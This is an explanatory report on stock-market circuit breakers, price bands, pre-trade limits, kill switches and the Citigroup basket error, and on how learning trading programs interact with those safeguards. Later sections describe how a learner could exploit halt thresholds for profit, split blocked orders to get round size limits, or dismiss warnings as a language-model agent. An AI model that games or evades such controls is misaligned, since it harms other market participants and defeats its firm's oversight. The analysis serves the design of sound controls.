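A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that pauses trading or bars trades outside a price range. Whether it can stop a cascade depends largely on which price it monitors and what reference price it uses for comparison. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, for example, trading never paused after the false headline because the reference price fell with the market. US exchanges use one rule for the whole stock market and another for individual stocks.

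### Halts for the whole US market

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 index with its closing value on the previous day.

| Fall from previous close | When the rule applies | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | at least 15 minutes |
| 13% (Level 2) | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | at least 15 minutes |
| 20% (Level 3) | any time | rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), so after a Level 1 halt, the index has to be down 13 percent before trading stops again. During the halt, traders can cancel their resting orders and send new ones for the auction that reopens each stock. The exchange cancels hidden orders and rejects any order that must execute immediately.

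Regulators have had trouble choosing the thresholds. The first version, approved in 1988 after the 1987 crash, set them in points on the Dow Jones index. The lowest, 250 points, was a 12 percent fall at the time but only 4.5 percent by 1996, according to the SEC's 2022 review of the rules. The exchanges raised it to 350 points, but by October 1997 that was also only about 4.5 percent, and a fall of that size halted trading for the first time. The next version started at 10 percent and did not trigger in the 2010 flash crash, when the market was down 9 percent at its lowest. The present levels date from 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in March 2022. They remain in force, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced an industry-wide test for 11 April.

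### Price bands for single stocks

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) replaced the single-stock pauses in force on the day of Knight's failure. It sets a price band for each stock and bars trades outside it. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current settings. For stocks in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 (an index of large US companies) priced above $3, the band extends 5 percent either side of a reference price. For most other stocks above $3, it extends 10 percent. The 5 percent bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

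The reference price is the average price of all trades in the previous five minutes. The system updates it only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent, and no more than once every 30 seconds.

When the best ask falls to the lower band, or the best bid rises to the upper one, the stock enters a limit state. Trading can continue at the band but not beyond it. If the orders at the band are filled or cancelled within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on every US market.

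In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and about one in nine led to a pause. That made 10,763 pauses, or 43 a day. Nearly all the pauses were in smaller companies' stocks and in funds. The thousand or so large companies together averaged fewer than one a day. The committee made no substantive change to the rule in 2025 and saw no need to adjust the bands.

### A burst of selling, second by second

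Suppose a large company's stock has traded 400 times in the past five minutes at an average price of $100. The price bands are at $95 and $105 when a burst of sell orders arrives.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Sellers start to use up the bids, and the price drops by about 25 cents a second. |
| 11:00:10 | The stock trades at $97.50. The rule has not yet done anything. |
| 11:00:20 | Sellers fill the last bid at $95.00. The next bid is $94.90, where nobody may trade, so sellers queue at $95.00 and the limit state begins. |
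| 11:00:21 to 11:00:34 | Buyers take 2,500 shares at $95.00, but sellers add another 4,000. |
| 11:00:35 | Shares are still on offer at $95.00, and the five-minute pause begins. |
| 11:05:35 | The stock reopens with an auction. |

In the auction, every trade happens at one price, chosen so that as many shares as possible change hands. Suppose sellers offer 5,000 shares at any price. Buyers who arrived during the pause want 2,000 shares at up to $98, another 3,000 at up to $97 and 4,000 more at up to $95. At $97, buyers want exactly 5,000 shares, so all 5,000 trade at $97. That becomes the new reference price, with bands at $92.15 and $101.85. If selling resumes, the stock can fall another 5 percent before the next pause.

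The number of trades in the burst also matters, because the reference price is an average over trades that isn't weighted by their size. If the burst consists of 100 trades at an average of $97.50, the five-minute average drops to $99.50, which is too small a change to move the reference price. If the same shares are split into 300 smaller trades, the average reaches $99 just before the price gets to $95. The lower band then moves to about $94.05, and the limit state starts later. The rule's arithmetic therefore implies that many small orders can push the band away from a falling price more effectively than a few large ones, and exploratory orders tend to be small.

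### Futures, European venues and overnight trading

Futures exchanges use much shorter pauses, like the five-second one just before the recovery in May 2010. They also limit how far prices can fall outside US stock-market hours. If S&P 500 futures are down 7 percent overnight, trading stops until somebody is willing to buy at that price, according to NBC Miami. The limit was 5 percent until October 2020, when CME raised it to match the first market-wide threshold for stocks. After a market-wide halt, futures now restart five minutes before stocks, which gives traders a price for the whole index before they price the individual stocks.

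Many European venues respond to a sharp price move with a volatility interruption. When the next trade would fall outside a set price range, the venue stops matching orders one by one and holds an auction that lasts a few minutes. Traders can still submit orders during the auction, which ends by setting a new price. Each venue chooses its own ranges and durations, and some keep the ranges secret.

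The main change in 2026 was in overnight trading. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026), US exchanges began trading overnight on 6 December and now close for only an hour a day between Sunday evening and Friday. Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8 percent of all trading between April and June. In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) had approved price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m.

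The overnight bands are 20 percent wide and stay fixed all night. The lower band is 20 percent below either the closing price or the last trade before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. A stock that closed at $100 and last traded at $97 therefore can't trade below $77.60. Reaching the band doesn't start a pause. The listing exchange may choose to halt the stock, which then stays halted for the rest of the night.

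Neither set of bands applies between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m. or between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. The exchanges set no bands in the early morning so that prices could respond fully to company news. An agent that repeats a strategy day and night, as Robinhood's planned Loops feature will allow, could trade under narrow bands, wide bands and no bands within a single day.

### What a pause is meant to do

A trading pause gives slower buyers time to arrive. A pension fund that would buy a $100 stock at $95 may need several minutes to notice the price and approve the purchase. If such buyers double the number of resting bids, a feedback gain of 1.2 drops to 0.6, and the cascade fades.

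Firms can also use a trading halt to check their programs. Knight's staff probably could not have found their fault in five minutes, since they failed to find it in much longer. But they could have disconnected the router in that time if they had known to do so.

A pause can also break the chain of responses, but only for some automated responders. When the stock in the example rises from $95 to $97 at the reopening, a trend follower that compares the price with its level a few minutes earlier might start buying. A stop-loss order at $98 would still trigger a sale. A fund whose lender had asked for more margin would also still sell, because a pause doesn't give it any money.

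European evidence suggests that volatility interruptions help but leave much of the uncertainty about prices unresolved. Zimmermann (2014), in *Price Discovery in European Volatility Interruptions*, examined about 1,800 interruptions on Xetra, the main German trading system, and found that the auctions held during them removed 36 percent of the uncertainty about the price on average. Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, in *Managing excess volatility*, found that prices in Germany and Spain were significantly less volatile after interruptions.

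For US stocks, Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that prices tended to return to within their old bands after a pause. One would expect this if many pauses began because buyers were briefly absent, rather than because the company was suddenly worth less. But exchanges cancelled no fewer trades than under the earlier single-stock pauses, although reducing cancellations was one of the new rule's aims.

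Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, concluded that a suspension may not improve trading in the suspended stock but helps to keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks when the market is falling. This finding favours halts as a defence against cascades, which pass from one stock to the next.

### 24 August 2015: when pauses got in the way

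On Monday 24 August 2015, US stocks opened sharply lower after heavy selling in Asia. SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened down 5.2 percent, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. According to the summary of an SEC staff study, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the number of shares on offer near the best prices in the opening minutes was more than 70 percent below normal for the largest companies and more than 90 percent below for exchange-traded funds.

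There were 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three per product.

Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of such a fund close to the value of the stocks it holds, but to do this they need to know what the stocks are worth and be able to trade them. Many stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, and by 9:35 the exchange had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks.

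A fund might have half its money in stocks that have opened 8 percent lower and half in stocks that haven't opened yet. A computer that uses Friday's prices for the unopened stocks will calculate that the fund's value is down 4 percent. If those stocks are really down 8 percent too, the fund's value is down 8 percent. When the fund trades at 6 percent below Friday's price, it looks cheap by the first measure and expensive by the second. An arbitrageur who can't tell which is right, and who may find trading in the fund paused before the trade is complete, has good reason not to trade.

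The same problem kept the market-wide halt from triggering. The halt required a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500, but the official index used Friday's prices for stocks that had not opened on their main exchange. It therefore showed a fall of only 5.2 percent, when recent trades implied about 8 percent.

Late openings can't be the full explanation. Nadig points out in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* (2015) that the large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 had just as big a gap at the opening, although it holds no stocks listed in New York. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. That evidence suggests the pauses were at first a symptom of the trouble, though they may then have prolonged it. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that exchanges' differing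 rules for reopening may have added to the volatility. Nadig adds that 60 percent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows, so most of them interrupted a recovery. The bands are still the same width in both directions.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide trading halts at the start of January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5 percent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time reaching the second within ten minutes of the reopening. The authorities then abandoned the rule.

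*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and increased volatility. The narrow gap of two points between the thresholds may be one reason. Suppose an index has hit the first threshold with three hours of trading left, and that it moves at random, typically by 2 percent an hour. The chance that it falls another two points and reaches the second threshold is about 56 percent, even if no trader reacts to the prospect of a halt. With a gap of six points, as in the United States, the chance is about 8 percent.

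This rough calculation also gives some support to the idea that traders rushed to sell. At the same volatility, the chance of a two-point fall within ten minutes is about one in 70, yet it happened twice in one week. Either the market was far more volatile than 2 percent an hour when it reopened, or fear of the second halt sped up the fall. Prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because that fear would also have raised volatility.

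### The four US halts of March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, US trading halted at the 7 percent threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Some options kept trading after the halt signal, and the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of those trades.

The index fell further after each halt, reaching lows of 8.0, 9.6, 12.2 and 9.8 percent below the previous close. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers nevertheless concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices became less volatile afterwards.

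The SEC accepted that the mechanism had worked and had done no apparent harm, but found the evidence for a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and volatility usually falls during the morning with or without a halt. The SEC's reading is more convincing, and four halts in ten days could hardly have shown whether halts calm the market. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the thresholds, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

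### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-developed theory of the "magnet effect", the idea that a threshold attracts the price. In this theory, investors know that they won't be able to adjust their positions during a halt. As Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, shares are riskier to hold when investors can't sell them, so some sell before the halt, and the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers willing to hold the shares through it. That fall brings the price closer to the threshold and makes the next investor more anxious to sell.

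A fund that has borrowed to buy shares can have a strong motive to sell before a halt. Suppose it holds $300,000 of shares and is willing to lose up to $6,000. If it can always sell before the price has dropped by 2 percent, the position is just within its limit. If the market may close for the day and reopen 10 percent lower, the position could lose $30,000, so the fund has to sell $240,000 of shares before the halt to stay within its limit.

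Chen and colleagues tested the theory on E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and large downward moves became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold, as the model predicts. But volatile markets are more likely to get close to a threshold in the first place, so some of this pattern would probably appear without any halts. Narrower evidence comes from China, where individual stocks also have daily price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of rising stocks toward their upper limits was up to six times as strong when the index came near a market-wide halt. That result comes from a small group of stocks, and the sixfold increase appears in only one of the paper's measures.

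Other studies find the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 interruptions on two large European venues. Trading became slower and less aggressive near the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. This was true whether or not the venue published its thresholds and whether or not high-frequency traders were active. According to Markets Media's *Circuit breakers effective for managing volatility*, researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the US halts in March 2020. The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, so it isn't neutral. The US working group also saw no magnet effect, noting that the index fell by 6.07 percent on 11 March and then turned back.

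Much of this disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of halt. A European interruption ends within minutes in an auction that anyone can join, so a trader has little reason to fear being locked in. In Chen and colleagues' model, the danger is a long closure, which in China would follow if prices fell only two percentage points beyond the first threshold. The theory is therefore plausible for halts that could end the trading day but has little support for short auctions in single stocks.

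Chen recommends setting thresholds based on a market's normal volatility, and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as price falls. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a halt triggered by volatility pulls prices toward it less strongly than one triggered by a price level. But a volatility trigger could fail to detect herding, because in Aldridge's model markets with and without herding can have the same short-term volatility.

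### How a halt looks to a learner

The studies of real halts don't separate learning programs from other traders, so the effect of halts on learners has to be worked out from the halt rules.

A trading pause leaves a gap in a learner's data, and the learner's designer has to decide how to handle it. Suppose a learner makes one decision a second with a discount factor of 0.99. It buys at $95.00 during the limit state, and the stock reopens at $97. If the program counts the five-minute pause as 300 decisions, it discounts the $2 gain to about 10 cents. If it counts the pause as one decision, the gain is worth $1.98. The same trade will hardly affect the learner's behavior under the first count, but will make the learner more likely to repeat it under the second. A program that fills the gap with the last price would also record 300 seconds without any price movement during a crisis.

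Rewards can also mislead a learner. If most stocks recover after a pause, as Moise and Flaherty found, a learner that sometimes buys at the lower band will learn to value buying there. This would help the market, since buying at the band ends a limit state. But sometimes the bad news is real, and the stock reopens at $80. With a learning rate of 0.1, that $15 loss would reduce an estimate of $2.00 only to $0.30, so the learner would buy again next time. Market-wide halts would have the opposite effect. The index fell further after all four halts in March 2020, so a learner with only those examples would learn to always sell at a 7 percent decline.

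Learners can also discover and exploit thresholds. Keeping thresholds secret offers limited protection, because anyone with detailed trading data can estimate them from past interruptions. Suppose a learner near the lower band sells 500 shares at an average of $95.20, which uses up the last bids and starts a limit state. It then buys 3,000 shares at $95.00 from other sellers and sells the remaining 2,500 at $97 after the pause, for a profit of $5,100. The learner would lose $7,400 if the stock reopened at $92, so the method works only as long as prices usually recover. As with momentum ignition, a learner could come upon this pattern through an exploratory order.

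Pauses may also synchronise agents that would otherwise act at different times. Wang and Saxena's language-model agents took about four minutes to decide, so a five-minute pause gives each one time to reconsider once. If 400 agents each decide to sell 300 shares, orders for 120,000 shares enter the reopening auction together instead of reaching the market over several minutes. An auction absorbs a large imbalance better than continuous trading does, but only if buyers have also used the pause to reconsider.

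Finally, a learner can't observe prices that a circuit breaker prevents. During the day, it may try selling a large company's stock in a falling market hundreds of times and never receive a price below the lower band. If its table of estimates doesn't include the time of day, it will apply the same estimates at 4:30 a.m., when buyers are few and no band applies.

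## Order limits, test environments and staged release

Circuit breakers respond to price moves regardless of who caused them. Other safeguards apply to a single program or firm, and several take effect before the program sends its first real order. A new trading program usually runs in a simulation and on an exchange's test system, then trades under tight limits, and finally trades normally under wider ones. In an emergency, a kill switch cancels the program's orders and stops it from sending more.

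### What the law requires

The main US rule is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, under which the SEC charged Knight Capital. It also covers brokers that give customers their direct access to exchanges, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers' controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to WilmerHale. Firms test the controls periodically and the chief executive certifies them every year, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. In March 2026, *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, a guide from the compliance company DFIN, still described the rule as current.

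The European Union is more specific about each stage. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets these duties for firms that trade by algorithm:

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Development | Test the program in an environment separate from live trading |
| Connection to a venue | Check that the program works with the venue's matching system and data |
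| Release | Set limits in advance on securities, orders, positions and venues |
| Normal use | Block orders that exceed price, value, volume or message limits |
| Emergency | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | Review and validate its programs and controls |

A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges and other trading venues to review their systems every year, set conditions for their members' order limits and kill switches, and check once a year that members comply.

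Both regulations remain in force. In April 2025 ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, proposed new standards for venues on circuit breakers and resilience. The Commission then had three months to decide whether to endorse them, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers*. In February 2026, ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explained how national supervisors should apply the rules for trading firms.

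The United Kingdom kept the EU's rules for trading firms after it left. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, published a review of firms that trade with their own money. The review introduced no new rules, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Another law firm, CMS, reports that most of the firms understood their duties but that their compliance varied significantly.

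### Three meanings of "sandbox"

People in finance and AI use the word "sandbox" for three different arrangements, and a program can be safe in one sense but not in another.

In software engineering, a sandbox is an isolated environment where a program runs with no connection to the exchange, so even a badly faulty order cannot reach it. The EU requires roughly this for testing. Isolation protects the market only if it is complete, and in 2026 several AI developers learned that supposedly closed test environments were connected to real outside systems. Test data can also leak into live trading, as it did in 2011 when Knight accidentally traded on it.

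A sandbox can also mean a simulated market with artificial prices and traders. Running the simulation on an isolated computer doesn't make it realistic. For example, a program that trades against a random number generator learns nothing about how other traders respond, even though it is isolated.

Some trials supervised by regulators involve real customers or markets. The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, for example, supports firms that are ready to put an AI system into live use. A live trial can reveal responses that no simulation contains. But the orders are real, so only the limits on them protect other traders.

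### Why recorded prices are not enough

The simplest simulation replays a recording of real orders. Suppose a learner trains on yesterday's recording and sells 600 shares at 11:00. The simulator removes the bids that the sale used up, but the recorded orders that follow still arrive at the same times and in the same sizes as they did yesterday, when nobody had sold those 600 shares. Trend followers therefore don't sell in response, and market makers don't cancel their bids.

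In a replay, the feedback gain g is therefore zero, whatever its value in the real market. If the real g is 0.8, the full price move is five times the direct impact. A learner trained only on recordings would estimate its effect on the price at a fifth of the true size and send orders that are too large. A longer recording wouldn't help, because no part of it contains a response to the learner.

A replay can also become inconsistent. If the learner buys shares that another trader bought in the recorded data, the simulator must either sell the same shares twice or cancel the other trader's purchase. If it cancels the purchase, it must also estimate what that trader would have done instead. Replays are still useful for finding programming errors and for testing orders so small that nobody would have reacted to them.

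Simulated traders can react, but only in the ways their designer has chosen. In Wang and Saxena's market, whether the agents deepened a crash depended on the choice of language model. A learner can also adapt to unrealistic features of a simulation. The value traders in that market were never wrong and never ran out of money, so a learner trained there would find that buying after a fall was almost always profitable.

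Nobody knows the mix of programs in a real market, so passing a single realistic-looking simulation is weak evidence of safety. Designers can learn more by running the learner at several values of g, say 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, and with market makers that withdraw when prices swing. If the learner behaves acceptably only at the low values, they know which conditions to watch for after release.

### The exchange's test system

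The next stage is a conformance test, which checks whether the program can communicate with a particular exchange. Under the European Commission's rules for trading firms, the test checks whether the program interacts correctly with the system that matches orders and processes the exchange's data properly. It does not evaluate the trading strategy, so a program with a disastrous strategy can still pass.

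Exchanges must also offer a way to test how programs react to disorderly markets. Some provide dummy securities for this purpose. But the European Commission's rules for venues don't require firms to use these facilities. A firm can test elsewhere and declare to the exchange that it has done so, and the exchange doesn't have to check whether the tests were adequate.

The yearly stress tests mostly concern computing capacity. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest volume of trades, from the previous six months. This tests whether the firm's computers can keep up in a crisis, but not whether its orders would make the crisis worse.

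### Release under tight limits

After these tests, and before the program trades with real money, EU firms must set limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The regulation doesn't specify how tight the limits should be or what a firm must learn before it relaxes them.

Tight limits reduce losses from mistakes, but they also slow learning. By the earlier rough calculation from Park and Van Roy's figures, a trader needs about 240 orders of 100,000 shares to estimate its immediate impact to within 10 percent. At one order every five minutes, or 78 a day, that takes about three days. If the firm caps orders at 10,000 shares, the same precision takes 24,000 orders, or 308 trading days. Few firms would keep a program on trial for over a year, so most would raise the limit while the impact of larger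 orders was still uncertain.

Small orders also can't reveal responses that begin only after a larger price move. If many investors have placed stop-loss orders 50 cents below the current price, a program whose orders each move the price by a tenth of a cent could trade for months without triggering them.

Crash risk can also rise sharply once the number of agents passes a threshold. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, going from 100 to 200 DeepSeek agents made crashes go from rare to nearly certain. A broker that doubled its number of customers at each stage could make that jump in one step, so smaller steps would help. A broker could also alternate between days with more and fewer active agents and compare price moves across the whole market, because comparing individual agents with each other would miss effects they all share.

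### Pre-trade limits in normal use

A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market if the order breaks a set bound on size, price or exposure. The EU requires several kinds, including price collars, which block orders at prices too far from the market, and caps on the value of each order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle, which counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and, after a set number of repeats, switches it off until a member of staff restarts it. Knight's router averaged 1,500 trades a second, so a throttle set at 1,000 would have stopped it in less than a second.

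Firms can easily bypass limits on single orders by accident, because each child order may be well within the limit even if the parent order is far too large. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders, partly to catch programs stuck in a loop.

A learner could get around an order limit without intending to. Suppose its firm blocks orders above 1,000 shares, and the learner tries to sell 5,000. The order fails, but five orders of 1,000 go through, so the learner learns to split large orders. ESMA already expects firms to stop traders from splitting blocked orders in this way. To do the same for a learner, the firm would have to count the total number of shares it orders over a period as well as the size of each order.

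The designer also has to decide how the program records a blocked order. If it records the order as a trade with a reward of zero, the learner will rate blocked orders the same as doing nothing and won't learn to stop sending them. A small penalty would discourage them, but the learner might then avoid similar orders in other markets or at other times of day, where the limit is different.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

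Firms use two types of pre-trade limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup had both on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system used a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

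A window appeared with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Only 65 concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. One soft block was supposed to warn of any basket above $100 million, but it couldn't display the basket's value without the price data. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks with one click. A final window displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

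| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended some after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

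The algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, so Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. That was still 24 times the intended amount. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

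Human monitoring did little to help. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed the mistake after 11 minutes and needed several attempts to cancel.

The same basket triggered both hard and soft blocks, which makes their effects unusually easy to compare. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, while the soft blocks, which were only warnings, stopped none of it. But the hard blocks applied only to individual orders of more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 its threshold was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled every order in the basket.

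Limits can also go out of date. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. The firm had raised the percentage from 5 to 15 during the March 2020 market turmoil and never reviewed it, so the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each of its systems separately. A test that followed an order from one system to the next could have revealed the gaps between them.

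Citigroup added the basket limit in London 11 days after the incident and cut the limit for a single order to $250 million. The basket limit is still very loose for small trades. If a trader entered a $58 million basket at 50 times its proper size, it would total $2.9 billion, which is twice what Citigroup sold in May 2022 but below the $4 billion limit. A fixed limit has to leave room for the largest legitimate trade. A limit based on the customer's request, or on the program's usual orders, would catch more mistakes.

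An earlier incident at the firm shows how a limit can cause trouble. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of the same company at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders would have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected. They split it into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares with no price limit, just before the close. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The share price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

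Soft blocks don't work well for automated traders. A program with no instructions for handling a warning will ignore it, and a language-model agent with a task to finish may dismiss it as readily as the Citigroup trader did. A warning to an agent is useful only if it also pauses the order until a person has looked at it.

### A budget for exploration

Ordinary limits treat an exploratory order like any other. A designer can also limit exploration within the learning process itself. In constrained exploration, the learner's task is to

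maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ B

where the cost is whatever the designer wants to limit, such as how far the learner moves the price, and B is the budget. A common method subtracts w × cost from each reward. The charge w goes up while the average cost is over budget and comes down when it is under.

Suppose a learner can send orders for 1,000 shares, which earn $10 and move the price by 0.05 percent, or for 3,000 shares, which earn $24 and move it by 0.15 percent. Without a charge for moving the price, it will always choose the larger order. At a charge of $140 per percentage point of movement, both orders are worth $3. If the learner then chooses each half the time, the average movement is 0.10 percent. This exactly meets an average budget of 0.10 percent, but half of the orders exceed that figure.

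A budget of this kind limits the average disturbance but not the worst one. The charge also has no effect until the learner has observed the costs, so the learner may exceed the budget many times while learning. A market that can't tolerate a large disturbance also needs a hard cap on orders, enforced in a part of the system the learner can't change.

Suppose the firm wants to cap order size so that the total price move, including other programs' responses, stays within 0.05 percent, and each 1,000 shares directly move the price by 0.01 percent. Under the feedback formula, the total move is the direct move divided by 1 − g. At g = 0.8, an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 percent, so the cap is 1,000 shares. If g rises to 0.9, the same order moves the price by 0.10 percent.

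| Feedback gain g | Total move from 1,000 shares | Largest order within 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 2,500 shares |
| 0.8 | 0.05% | 1,000 shares |
| 0.9 | 0.10% | 500 shares |
| 0.95 | 0.20% | 250 shares |
| 1 or more | no limit | none |

The table varies g but holds the direct impact fixed, whereas in practice both rise when liquidity falls. If market makers withdraw a fifth of the resting orders, each sale moves the price 1.25 times as far, and g rises from 0.8 to 1. No order is then small enough under this formula. A cap based on a calm week could therefore fail after a fairly ordinary loss of liquidity.

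ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the market impact of their orders during the trading day and adjust their limits accordingly. For a learning agent, this is sensible but slow, since measuring impact takes many orders. Linking exploration to the order book, which the program can read directly, would be quicker. For example, the firm could halve the cap when the number of resting orders falls by a tenth and stop exploration when it falls by a fifth. An exploratory order could still cause a disturbance if the order book emptied just after it arrived.

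The cap must also cover the total size of orders placed in quick succession. If a learner sells 1,000 shares ten times before other programs have finished responding to the first sale, the price moves by about 0.5 percent at g = 0.8, even though each order is within the cap.

### Kill switches

The European Commission's rules require a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. The firm must also know which program, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one sender without stopping the others. Its monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds. Trading venues also need a kill switch, in case a firm can't or won't use its own.

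Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares that had to be sold. A kill switch also doesn't stop other firms' programs from responding to what has already happened. In the worked example, the exploratory order moves the price by 0.01 percent directly, and responses add another 0.04 percent. If the firm shuts down the learner just after that order trades, most of the move is still to come. Only a pre-trade limit can reduce the effect of that first order, because a kill switch just prevents later ones.

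Shutting down a program may make a fall worse. If the program is a market maker that supplies a fifth of the resting orders, cancelling them has the same effect as any other withdrawal of that size and can raise g from 0.8 to 1. The rules therefore also require firms to be able to shut down their programs without causing disorderly trading. For example, a market maker could stop trading against others' resting orders but leave some small resting orders of its own in place for a few minutes.

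A person may be too slow to use the switch. Citigroup's trader took 11 minutes to notice the mistake, and a fast program can do a lot of damage in that time. An automatic trigger is much quicker, and it should probably depend on position sizes and the number of orders rather than on losses alone, which in Knight's case could have appeared too late.

### Learning after release

Testing rules are written on the assumption that a firm trades with the program it tested. In the EU, firms must test again after a "material change", which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, risk or compliance. ESMA lists "Retraining or modifying machine learning components" among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

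A learner that updates its estimates after every trade may change thousands of times a day, too often for a firm to retest it each time. But if the firm waits for one large change, it may never retest. Suppose a learner sells in 10 percent of cases when the price has dropped sharply, and the share rises by a tenth of a percentage point each day. No daily change looks material, but after 250 trading days it sells in 35 percent of cases. The firm would notice if it ran the current program on a fixed set of test situations every night and compared the results with those of the version that passed the tests. Comparing them only with the previous night's results would show almost no change.

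Agents that learn by writing notes are harder to classify. The language model isn't retrained, but a note such as "selling early worked last time" can change what the agent does the next morning. ESMA's general definition seems broad enough to include this, although its list of examples doesn't mention it.

Firms could avoid the problem by not letting programs learn while they trade. A firm would release a fixed copy, collect data, train a new version offline, test it and release it. This fits the existing rules well. But the program couldn't adapt between releases, which may be when adaptation is most valuable. Copies that all update on the same day could also begin to explore together.

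If a program learns in the live market, testing can't establish what it will do next month, so its limits have to apply whatever it has learned. A cap of 1,000 shares works equally well if the program becomes more aggressive, provided the program can't alter the cap. The firm still has to review the cap as the market changes, as Citigroup's forgotten 15 percent setting shows.

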